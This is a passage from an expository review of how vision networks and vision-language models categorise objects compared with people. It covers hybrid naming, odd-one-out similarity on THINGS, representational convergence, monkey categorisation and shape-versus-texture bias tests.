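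A real embedding has no separate entry for fur, and a generator does more than average embeddings, because it uses what it learned in training to turn the midpoint into a picture. If the midpoint between "pet" and "fish" is close to the embeddings of captions about goldfish, the picture may well show a bowl. This would resemble the way people use parrots to describe pet birds. The training data probably has no such pictures for a boar and a toaster. A midpoint may not produce a blend at all, and *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) notes that earlier research had not established when it does.

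### Giving hybrids a name

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave 90 objects invented names and directly compared how far people and vision-language models extended each name. Thirty objects were familiar, such as a chair named "blomwich", 30 resembled nothing in the real world, and 30 combined familiar things. Some of the combined objects merged two shapes, such as a boar-toaster, and others gave one shape an unusual surface, such as a lion with bird feathers.

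The researchers generated a picture of each object with Gemini 3 Pro Image and altered it in 11 ways. Some alterations affected only the image quality, size or colours. Others changed the surface, background or drawing style, deformed the shape, or added or removed parts. Each alteration had up to 20 steps, and each step usually started from the previous step's result. The full set contains 19,176 images.

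In the naming test, a model saw the original picture with its invented name, four similar-looking images with other one-word captions, and an altered version of the original with a blank to fill in. In the rating test, it saw only the original and the altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed that both could have the invented name. Thirty people also did the rating test on a sample of 800 pairs, and each pair received three ratings.

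The five models used the invented names least for familiar objects and most for completely new ones. Composed objects came in between, and models used the names slightly more for unusual surfaces than for merged shapes. A likely reason is that familiar words compete with the invented ones. A chair already has a name, and a boar-toaster could be called "boar" or "toaster". The result therefore reflects how strongly a model prefers familiar words, and a model that answers "toaster" may still distinguish the hybrid from ordinary toasters.

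In the rating test, alterations mostly had similar effects on people's and models' ratings. Adding or removing parts lowered people's ratings fastest, followed by deforming the shape and simplifying the drawing style. Changing the colour or background had little effect on most models' ratings. Across seven kinds of alteration at eight levels each, the rank correlation between the average human ratings and a model's ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o Mini.

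A rank correlation compares only the order of the ratings. If people rate three pictures 5, 3 and 1, and a model rates them 7, 6 and 5, the correlation is perfect although the model accepts all three. The actual results followed this pattern. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"). Most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6, so they applied the name to objects that people rejected.

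People's ratings also depended on whether the object was familiar. By the last step, they rated altered versions of new objects about two points lower than those of familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly differed between the two types. Tür and colleagues connect this to people's essentialism about familiar categories. A simpler explanation is that people know from experience how much chairs can vary, but have seen only one example of the new object. They may treat "blomwich" as another word for "chair" and apply what they know, without any belief about hidden essences.

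### How much the naming experiment shows

The models may give high ratings partly because they tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. To check this, the researchers gave one of the models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of pictures showing entirely different objects. It most often gave a 3, but it rated 30% of the pairs 6, meaning it agreed that both objects could have the same name. Each of the 30 human participants rejected all five of the unrelated pairs they saw as attention checks. A high rating is therefore weak evidence of a broad category, at least for Qwen2-VL.

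The models' answers also depended on the test. The correlation between the naming and rating tests was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.29 for GPT-4o Mini, the model whose ratings were closest to people's. A claim about what GPT-4o Mini includes in a category should therefore specify which test was used.

The researchers checked 100 pairs of consecutive steps in the image sequences by hand and found 18 flawed, because the requested change was missing or something else had changed too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, had earlier helped to check and clean the images, so its ratings may partly reflect the standards it applied when deciding which alterations were visible enough.

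None of the five models was among the strongest of 2026. The three open ones have only 7 or 8 billion weights, and GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are small commercial models from earlier generations. Stronger models may draw the boundary closer to where people do, so the finding does not establish a limit on vision-language models in general.

### Hybrids by artists and by models

The naming experiment used hybrids from a generator, but people also make them. For *Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) worked with professional artists to collect 666 pictures that combine two everyday objects. In a fusion, such as a fish merged with a tube of toothpaste, both objects remain visible. In a replacement, one object takes the other's place, as when soda cans stand in for sticks of dynamite. The arrangement can then suggest an object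 that is barely visible, so recognising both categories in the shapes is not always necessary.

People and 11 vision-language models had to identify the two objects, choose the attributes that link them and interpret the picture's message. Members of the public found 70% of the objects, and 53% of the objects they named were correct. For GPT-4o, the figures were 85% and 76%. In comparisons of the interpretations, experts won 78% of the time, GPT-4o 74% and the public 51%. Peng's team quotes an expert who saw the soda cans as a warning that too much soda slowly destroys the drinker's health, and a member of the public who wrote "A taste explosion". GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, so it may have favoured its own style. A model that does well on these tasks may still draw hybrids badly.

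Peng and colleagues then compared experts' pictures with generated ones for pairs such as a pistol and a megaphone. The generated pictures were more creative when the procedure included an explicit step to identify attributes linking the two objects. This fits Hampton's finding that people look for such links when they imagine impossible objects. It also suggests that poor planning can lead to a poor result even if the generator could draw a better hybrid.

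Language models can write such plans without drawing anything. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, gave 14 models 400 picture briefs, some of which asked them to combine two concepts. GPT-5.4 scored highest on these, followed by DeepSeek V4. The researchers call combination the most demanding of their four kinds of task, because the plan must merge the concepts, not just place them side by side. However, they standardised the scores within each kind of task, so the scores can be used to compare models but not the difficulty of the tasks.

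### Three ways to score a hybrid

Human ratings are the most direct evidence of whether people accept a hybrid, but their value depends on what raters are asked. Rankings like those in Olearo and colleagues' study don't show whether people consider any of the pictures a single kind of thing. It is better to ask separately how many objects the picture shows, what they are, and whether one new name would suit them.

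Automatic similarity scores are easier to obtain. An encoder such as CLIP measures how similar the picture is to "boar" and to "toaster", and the lower similarity becomes the score. A picture dominated by one category therefore scores poorly, because an ordinary boar has little similarity to "toaster".

Scoring a hybrid by its similarity to each word doesn't penalise an image of two separate objects. Suppose the embedding of "boar" is (1, 0, 0) and that of "toaster" is (0, 1, 0), with the third number reserved for anything that belongs to neither. If the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of its objects' embeddings, as Uselis and colleagues found for CLIP, a boar beside a toaster gives (1, 1, 0), which has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, to each word. A fused boar-toaster with some features of its own, such as slots in a living hide, might give (1, 1, 1), which has a similarity of only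 1/√3, or 0.58, to each word. The two separate objects therefore score higher than the fused hybrid.

In this example, no picture can score higher than the boar beside the toaster. The two words have perpendicular embeddings, so the squares of a picture's similarities to them can't add up to more than 1, and the lower similarity can't exceed 0.71. The score therefore penalises every emergent feature, although such features are much of what people add when they imagine impossible objects. Real embeddings of two words are rarely perpendicular, so the limit will differ, but the score still doesn't measure whether the categories share one body.

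An investigator can check for this problem with a control picture of a boar and a toaster pasted side by side on a plain background. If the control scores as high as the hybrids that people accept as one kind of thing, the measure is not detecting fusion.

A vision-language model can answer the same questions as a human rater, including how many objects a picture shows. The evidence for such judges is encouraging but limited. In Peng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agreed with two experts on 85% and 82% of 200 comparisons, but these concerned written interpretations of pictures. Luo and colleagues used a judge to compare written plans. Its agreement with the human majority about novelty was 20.9 percentage points higher when its checklist included the clichés for that particular brief than when the checklist was generic. A specific checklist would probably also help a judge of hybrids, with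 questions such as whether the slots are part of the animal's body.

Qwen2-VL tended to agree, so an investigator should also show the judge pictures that it ought to reject, such as the pasted control and an ordinary boar. The investigator should report how often the judge accepts both these pictures and the hybrids.

An invented name can test whether a hybrid can serve as a category with more than one member, which none of these scores measures. The investigator shows one boar-toaster, calls it a "dax", and asks which other pictures show a dax: a boar-toaster in another pose and colour, an ordinary boar, an ordinary toaster, or a boar standing beside a toaster. Someone who has formed the intended category should accept only the first. Accepting the ordinary boar would suggest that they think "dax" means "boar", and accepting the last picture would suggest that they think it means any scene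 containing both.

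## Comparing the network's arrangement of categories with human similarity judgements

An invented name shows which pictures a person or model puts in one category, but not how that category relates to others. A network could recognise every lizard and still represent lizards as more like leaves than dogs, perhaps because lizards and leaves are often green. Researchers look for such differences by comparing people's similarity judgements with the similarities between the network's embeddings.

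### The odd-one-out task

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees images of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. This shows which pair they find most similar without asking them to rate similarity numerically.

To get the network's answer, an investigator runs the three images through it, takes their embeddings from one layer, and computes the similarity of each pair, for example as a dot product. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. If the similarity is 0.7 for the lizard and the leaf, 0.4 for the lizard and the dog, and 0.2 for the leaf and the dog, the network's odd one out is the dog. Most people would choose the leaf, because the other two are animals. The network's accuracy is the share of human choices that it matches, and random guessing would match a third of them.

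Most of this research uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. It includes 4.7 million human judgements from 12,340 participants, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). But 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people have judged fewer than one in 200. Pairs are much better covered, with each appearing about eight times on average.

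People often disagree about a triplet, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. If 60% of people pick the leaf as the odd one out, 30% the dog and 10% the lizard, no single answer can match more than 60% of them. The best achievable score is called the noise ceiling. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates it at 67.67% for THINGS, based on how often people agree. A network that matches 50% of human choices is therefore about halfway between guessing (33%) and the ceiling.

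Random triplets rarely test a specific hypothesis. An investigator who suspects that a network associates dumbbells with arms could add triplets that show a dumbbell on the floor, a bare arm and a kettlebell. If the network consistently picks the kettlebell as the odd one out while people pick the arm, the association affects how the network arranges its categories, not just its score for one class.

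### Comparing all the similarities at once

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the network's whole arrangement of images with people's. The investigator lists the similarity of every pair of images, once for people and once for the network, then computes the correlation between the two lists. The example below uses three images and invented human values.

| Pair | Network | People |
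|---|---|---|
| lizard, leaf | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| lizard, dog | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| leaf, dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The correlation is 0.29. It is positive because the leaf and the dog come last in both lists, even though people and the network would pick different odd ones out.

A single correlation also doesn't show why people and a network agree. Suppose both group a lemon with a banana and choose a hammer as the odd one out. People may do this because the lemon and banana are fruit, and the network because they are yellow. The difference would show only in another triplet, such as a lemon, a plum and a yellow tennis ball, where people would group the lemon with the plum and the network would group it with the ball.

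The correlation can also understate how similar a model's representation is to people's. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* that people and a model may use the same properties but weight them differently. If people compare rocks mainly by lightness and a model compares them mainly by grain size, the overall correlation could be low even though people and the model represent both properties in the same way.

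### The properties behind the choices

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for these reasons by treating a network as a participant. They ran VGG-16, a classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, on 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then computed its choices for 20 million random triplets from the layer just before the output. The human data were the 4.7 million existing choices.

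They then fitted the same type of model to both sets of choices. It describes each object by a list of numbers y, most of them zero and none negative. The probability that objects i and j stay together when the third object is k is

P = e^(yᵢ·yⱼ) / (e^(yᵢ·yⱼ) + e^(yᵢ·yₖ) + e^(yⱼ·yₖ))

Fitting adjusts the lists to predict the choices and discards dimensions that apply to hardly any objects. The researchers started with 150 dimensions and ended up with 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. Since no value is negative, dimensions can't cancel each other out, and each can be interpreted as the amount of some property. The objects with the highest values suggest what the property is, such as being food or being round. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reports that a different method performed about as well on the same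 human choices, so the approach doesn't depend on one way of fitting the model.

To compare the two arrangements, Mahner and colleagues averaged P over every possible third object to get one similarity for each pair. The human and network similarities had a moderate correlation of 0.55. It took 40 of the network's 70 dimensions to reproduce 95% of what all 70 could explain, so the agreement came from many shared properties rather than a few.

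Two raters then classified each dimension as semantic (about what kind of thing the object is), visual, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most human dimensions were semantic. VGG-16 had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions, as did four other networks, though the difference was smaller for one of them, CLIP. Visual dimensions were most dominant in VGG-16's early layers, so measuring an earlier layer would have made the network's dimensions look even less like the human ones.

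The researchers also tested which dimensions determine individual choices by removing one dimension at a time and recording how much the probability of the original choice changed. Suppose, in a model of human choices, a lizard has values of 2 for "animal" and 1 for "green", a leaf has 0 and 1, and a dog has 2 and 0.

| Dimensions kept | Lizard·dog | Lizard·leaf | Leaf·dog | Probability of dropping the leaf |
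|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Only "green" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Only "animal" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

Removing the dimension "animal" reverses the choice in the triplet, while removing "green" makes almost no difference, so "animal" explains the choice. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16's. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the same procedure to find the dimension that best explains each human choice.

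People may draw on everything they know about objects when they judge similarity. Mahner and colleagues accept that people could still rely mainly on visual properties when they first recognise an object, so the difference found in similarity judgements may not extend to recognition. The wording of the task probably didn't cause the difference, because in a separate test with 300 triplets, people asked to consider the whole image answered much like those asked to consider only the object.

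### Dimensions that only looked alike

Many of VGG-16's dimensions seemed to match human ones. Mahner and colleagues checked what the dimensions responded to using heat maps, computer-generated images, and photographs whose colour, shape or background they had changed. All three methods largely supported the labels people had given the dimensions.

A direct comparison gave a different result. The researchers paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly, then looked for photographs that scored high on one and low on the other. The highest correlation was 0.80. But some animals scored high on the human "animal" dimension and very low on the network's version, while cages, mesh and natural objects that were not animals scored high on the network's version. The network's "string" dimension also included thin, curvy things that were not string.

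The mesh and cages could indicate a composite category, since many photographs show animals behind wire. They could also share some visual pattern with fur or scales. Photographs of empty cages and of animals in the open would help to separate these explanations. In either case, the strongest examples of a dimension were not enough to show that it matched a human one, and the researchers found the mismatches only by searching for them.

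### What differently built networks have in common

VGG-16's differences from people might be specific to that network, so researchers have also looked for what many networks share. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks that differed in random starting weights, design or training task. The dimensions were principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's responses vary most.

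Each dimension was scored on how well its values could be predicted from the other networks' responses, and separately on how well they could be predicted from brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs. Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, but a small group scored high on both. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the set of networks.

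Some of this relationship arises because the dimensions that account for most of a network's variation also tend to be shared. After controlling for this, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these matched the brain much less well, so learning contributes something that the statistics of photographs alone do not.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most widely shared dimensions of each trained network, and its RSA correlation with the visual cortex rose slightly on average. A LessWrong post on the paper calls this some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world has that structure. The result shows a common core, but it also shows that a high RSA correlation can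 depend on a handful of dimensions and reveal almost nothing about the thousands of others, which may include the unusual categories an investigator is looking for.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined which dimensions image networks have in common. They reduced the object representations of each of 162 networks to 50 dimensions and had people label a representative sample of these dimensions. People could identify no pattern in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least across networks, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Of the dimensions that recurred most, 80% were semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual.

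This fits the earlier results for VGG-16, because a network can have many visual dimensions even if the dimensions it shares with other networks are mainly semantic. The researchers also split each network's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half. The more shared half matched 42% of human choices, and the less shared half matched 37%.

Both figures are low. If the noise ceiling of about 68% applies here, the more widely shared half of the dimensions gets only a quarter of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Even the most widely shared dimension scored only 0.54 on a scale where 1 means an identical match in every network, though repeated runs on the same network typically reached just 0.84. A network's own similarities depended about as much on dimensions peculiar to it as on shared ones. Mahner and colleagues conclude that convergence is "far from complete".

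### Whether networks are converging on one arrangement

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models grow, the distances between photographs in the vision models become more like the distances between the matching captions in the language models. They propose that all such models are approaching a single statistical model of reality. If so, differences between networks, and perhaps between networks and people, should shrink as networks improve.

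Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent trend comes from how researchers measured it. With a limited number of images, embeddings with more entries can look similar by chance. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 24-layer networks have 576 chances of a good match, compared with 36 for two six-layer networks.

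To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which photographs and redid the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between a common measure of global similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction.

A local measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in two models. Its trend held, with a correlation of about 0.85 both before and after. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

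Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend when it applies to the best match across all layers. When they compared only the middle layers or only the last ones, global similarity after correction still increased with language model size. They consider global convergence an open question.

Models agree less about an image's nearest neighbours in larger test sets because they have to agree about much finer differences. Among 1,000 photographs, a lizard's ten nearest neighbours may be a variety of reptiles. Among a million, they may all be lizards of the same species in similar poses. A figure for shared neighbours therefore means little without the number of images.

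The trend also depends on the quality of the text. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model still agree much less than two models of the same kind do.

Networks and people could agree completely about near neighbours and still disagree about the broad arrangement of categories. If each THINGS object has ten nearest neighbours, another object picked at random has only about a 1 in 185 chance of being one of them. Most random triplets therefore test the broad arrangement, such as whether lizards are closer to dogs or to leaves, and this is where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

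### Similarity judgements from vision-language models

Researchers can also get similarity judgements directly from a vision-language model. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment that collected odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Both models' choices yielded 66 dimensions, including some for animals and fine-grained patterns. These aligned strongly with human dimensions and with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places.

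Sanders and colleagues tested finer distinctions with 360 photographs of rocks. GPT-4o and other models rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers converted the ratings into positions in an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched the space to match one based on human ratings. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the human positions was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red-green hue. With ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the ratings did contain information about hue.

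The stretching removes differences in how much weight each property has. High correlations therefore show that the model's ratings reflect lightness and shininess, but not that these properties carry as much weight in the model's ratings as in people's.

A second test used an exemplar model, which assigns a rock to a category by its similarity to remembered examples. The exemplar model predicted people's classifications of 120 rocks better with similarities from GPT-4o or Llama 4 than with similarities from human ratings. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human-based space noisy, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o judges similarity in a more human way than people do.

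### Monkeys, people and language

Agreement between networks and brains could reflect what any visual system learns from the world. People also know what objects are for and where they come from, and they learn much of this through language. To explore this difference, researchers in 2026 trained three rhesus monkeys to sort photographs on a touchscreen. The monkeys dragged each picture to one of two boxes and received juice for correct choices, but they had to discover the rule themselves.

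They reached about 90% accuracy at separating animate from inanimate things within a week. They also learned to separate natural from artificial objects and mammals from other animals. With THINGS photographs, they did about as well on kinds of object missing from their training as on familiar kinds. Depending on the rule, they could still sort silhouettes, greyscale pictures or pictures with distorted textures, so no single obvious cue explains their success.

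The monkeys failed at two rules. On new pictures, they were right 46% to 64% of the time when separating fire-related objects, such as lighters, from water-related ones, such as taps. They performed at chance when separating objects from Western and Eastern cultures. Networks trained on images without language also did poorly, scoring 53% to 75% on fire and water and 46% to 60% on the two cultures. CLIP did better on both rules, and people were almost always right.

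The researchers then compared how well monkeys, people and networks did on each new picture across all the tasks. The monkeys' pattern of errors was closest to that of networks trained without language, such as AlexNet. The human pattern was closest to that of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from images and text.

This limits what the convergence results can show about human categories. Networks and brains may share the distinction between animals and objects because it is visible in photographs, while other human categories depend on knowledge that photographs convey only indirectly. A network could therefore match the visual cortex well and still arrange lighters and taps differently than people do.

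The evidence that language causes the difference is weaker. People made so few errors that their similarity to CLIP may mostly reflect CLIP's better scores on the two hardest rules, not a tendency to make the same mistakes. CLIP also learned from far more images than the ImageNet networks did, and its images were much more varied. To isolate the effect of language, researchers could train two networks on the same images, one with captions and one without, and test both on the monkeys' tasks.

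### When similarity depends on context

All these comparisons assume that two objects have a fixed similarity, which psychologists and philosophers have long disputed. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) review the main arguments in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*. The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that similarity has no single definition, because things can be alike in many ways. The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected treating similarity as distance, partly because people's judgements depend on context and partly because people can judge A to be more like B than B is like A. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can still predict human judgements well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context.

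The odd-one-out task includes some context, because the third object affects the choice. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might group as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. A model with fixed similarities can handle this case if milk is more similar to wine than to a tomato, and the tomato and milk are more similar to each other than either is to a table.

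A model with fixed similarities can't account for people changing their answer about the same three images when the context changes. Born and colleagues illustrate this with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The model groups the canoe with the cart, as vehicles, and picks the dog as the odd one out. When a picture of a deer provides the context, people group the dog with the cart, apparently because of the horse, and pick the canoe as the odd one out.

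Their method lets the context image change the weights. If x and y are the embeddings of two images after a learned adjustment, their similarity in context c is

s = xᵀA(c)y

where a small network computes the matrix A(c) from the embedding of the context image. In the simplest case, A(c) just gives each dimension a weight. Suppose the dimensions are "animal" and "vehicle", with values of (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (0.6, 0.8) for the cart. With equal weights, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the model drops the dog. If the deer doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the model drops the canoe.

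Born and colleagues tested this on three image encoders, each in its original form and in a version that several of the same researchers had earlier helped retrain to match human judgements. Including the context improved predictions of human choices in all six cases, by up to 15% over a model that had the learned adjustment but ignored the context. Context therefore still helped after retraining had made the encoders' fixed similarities more human-like.

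However, this test infers people's odd-one-out choices from a different task. Participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and selected the two most similar to it. The researchers then grouped those two with each of the six rejected images and treated the rejected image as the odd one out. But two images can resemble a third for different reasons without resembling each other. A horse and a lorry might both resemble a toy horse-drawn cart, the horse because of the animal and the lorry because of the wheels. A more direct test would show people the same triplet with different context images and ask each time which of the three doesn't belong.

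## Testing which cues decide membership and where a category ends

A person and a network can agree about ordinary photographs while relying on different cues, so researchers alter the images. They may combine the outline of one category with the surface of another to see which cue counts more. To find the limits of a category, they also compute strange images that a network can't distinguish from a photograph, or change a photograph so slightly that people barely notice but the network's answer changes.

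### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until the layout of a network's responses matches that for the cat photograph, and pairs of units respond together as much as they do for the elephant skin, regardless of where in the image this happens. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories, from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

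Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 of these images, and its answer matches the shape for 150 and the texture for 450. Its shape bias is 150/600, or 25%. The score leaves out the other 400 answers, which match neither cue.

On images whose shape and texture suggested different categories, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four classifiers trained on ImageNet scored far lower: AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Many researchers had assumed that such networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The networks may still have shape features. Olah and colleagues traced a car detector in GoogLeNet that responds to wheels below windows, but texture usually determined GoogLeNet's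 answers on these images.

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that classifies images using small patches. Each of its units receives input from only a small square of the image, so the network can't relate distant parts to one another. Geirhos and colleagues report that with squares 9 pixels wide, the correct ImageNet label was among its top five answers for 70.0% of images. With squares 33 pixels wide, this rose to 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on ImageNet therefore doesn't force a network to learn whole shapes, though an ordinary network may still learn them.

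### How the images and the score can mislead

Style transfer applies the texture to both the object and the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the visibility of the background. It also rose with the size of the object, since doubling a shape's width and height doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its area. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) faded the background to white, which increased shape bias in every model. With a completely white background, CLIP and the other vision transformers scored between 70% and 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels scored nearly 100%.

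The textures also contained shapes. The "bottle" texture, for example, showed many bottles side by side. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged those who were unsure to answer by shape.

Many of the cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture. Participants' answers scored 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers also usually restrict a network's answers to the 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all their ImageNet labels, an average of 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. Shape bias is calculated only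 from answers that match one or the other, so it would leave out the remaining three quarters.

A ratio also can't distinguish a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures from one that recognises 80% and 20%, because both have a shape bias of 80%. A damaged network can therefore look more human-like. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with less and less precision, the networks' accuracy fell but their shape bias rose.

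They therefore made separate images for shape and texture and measured sensitivity to each. An image scores 1 if the network ranks the correct label first among all labels, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. On this measure, the less precise networks became less sensitive to both cues. An ordinary ResNet-50 was almost equally sensitive to both, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. This near-even result is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers chose categories that networks can recognise from shape or texture alone and tried to make the two sets of images equally informative.

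### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in a photograph, instead of making cues conflict, and measure how much of the original accuracy remains. They disrupt shape by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They weaken texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people and 12 networks classified versions of 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

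| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was weak, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mostly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. Better training reduced this reliance without changing the network's design, and CLIP was the most similar to people.

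However, the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Removing more texture might have reduced accuracy much further, so the results don't show which cue matters more to the network. Comparing people and networks under the same treatment is safer. With the filter, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so that network depended more on fine surface detail than people did.

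The shuffle also helps to show whether an ordinary network works like BagNet. In an image 224 pixels wide, each square of the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so most 9-pixel patches stay intact. A network that used only such small patches should therefore lose little accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy, so it probably uses larger structures, although the unfamiliar seams between the squares may have contributed to the drop.

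The cues that matter also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

### Whether the parts have to be in the right place

A network might need intact parts but ignore their arrangement. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which show, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

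A variant of score addition produced the pairs. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the noise twice, once for "wolf" in the first arrangement and once for "elephant" in the second. The software then moves the pieces of the second estimate back to their places in the first arrangement and adds the two estimates.

A network gets a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. With nine categories, guessing would succeed for one pair in 81. BagNet scored close to that, as expected of a network that can't relate distant pieces. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels and a SigLIP model of the same size, trained on images and text, had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). On this test, the vision transformer scored 23.6% and the SigLIP model 77.8%. The best models came close to people's scores.

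Shape bias is a poor substitute for the anagram test. Geirhos and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, but Doshi and colleagues found that this kind of training had little or no effect on anagram scores. A network's shape bias can rise because the network responds less to texture, even if it gets no better at relating an object's parts.

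They also restricted which patches could exchange information in DINOv2, which scored 61.1%. The score fell sharply when patches in the middle layers could use information only from patches one or two steps away, but barely changed when they could use information only from more distant patches.

Failing the anagram test is more informative about a category than a low shape bias is. If a network gives the wolf and the elephant the same label, the arrangement of the pieces did not decide its answer. But the pictures look like paintings on grey backgrounds, so a network may also fail because it has seen few images like them.

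### Shape bias in vision-language models and generators

Vision-language models have a stronger shape bias than the early classifiers in the original cue-conflict test. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8% when models from 2023 and early 2024 chose from a list of categories. Prompts that favoured one cue could lower this bias to 49% or raise it to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image encoders also shifts them from texture towards shape.

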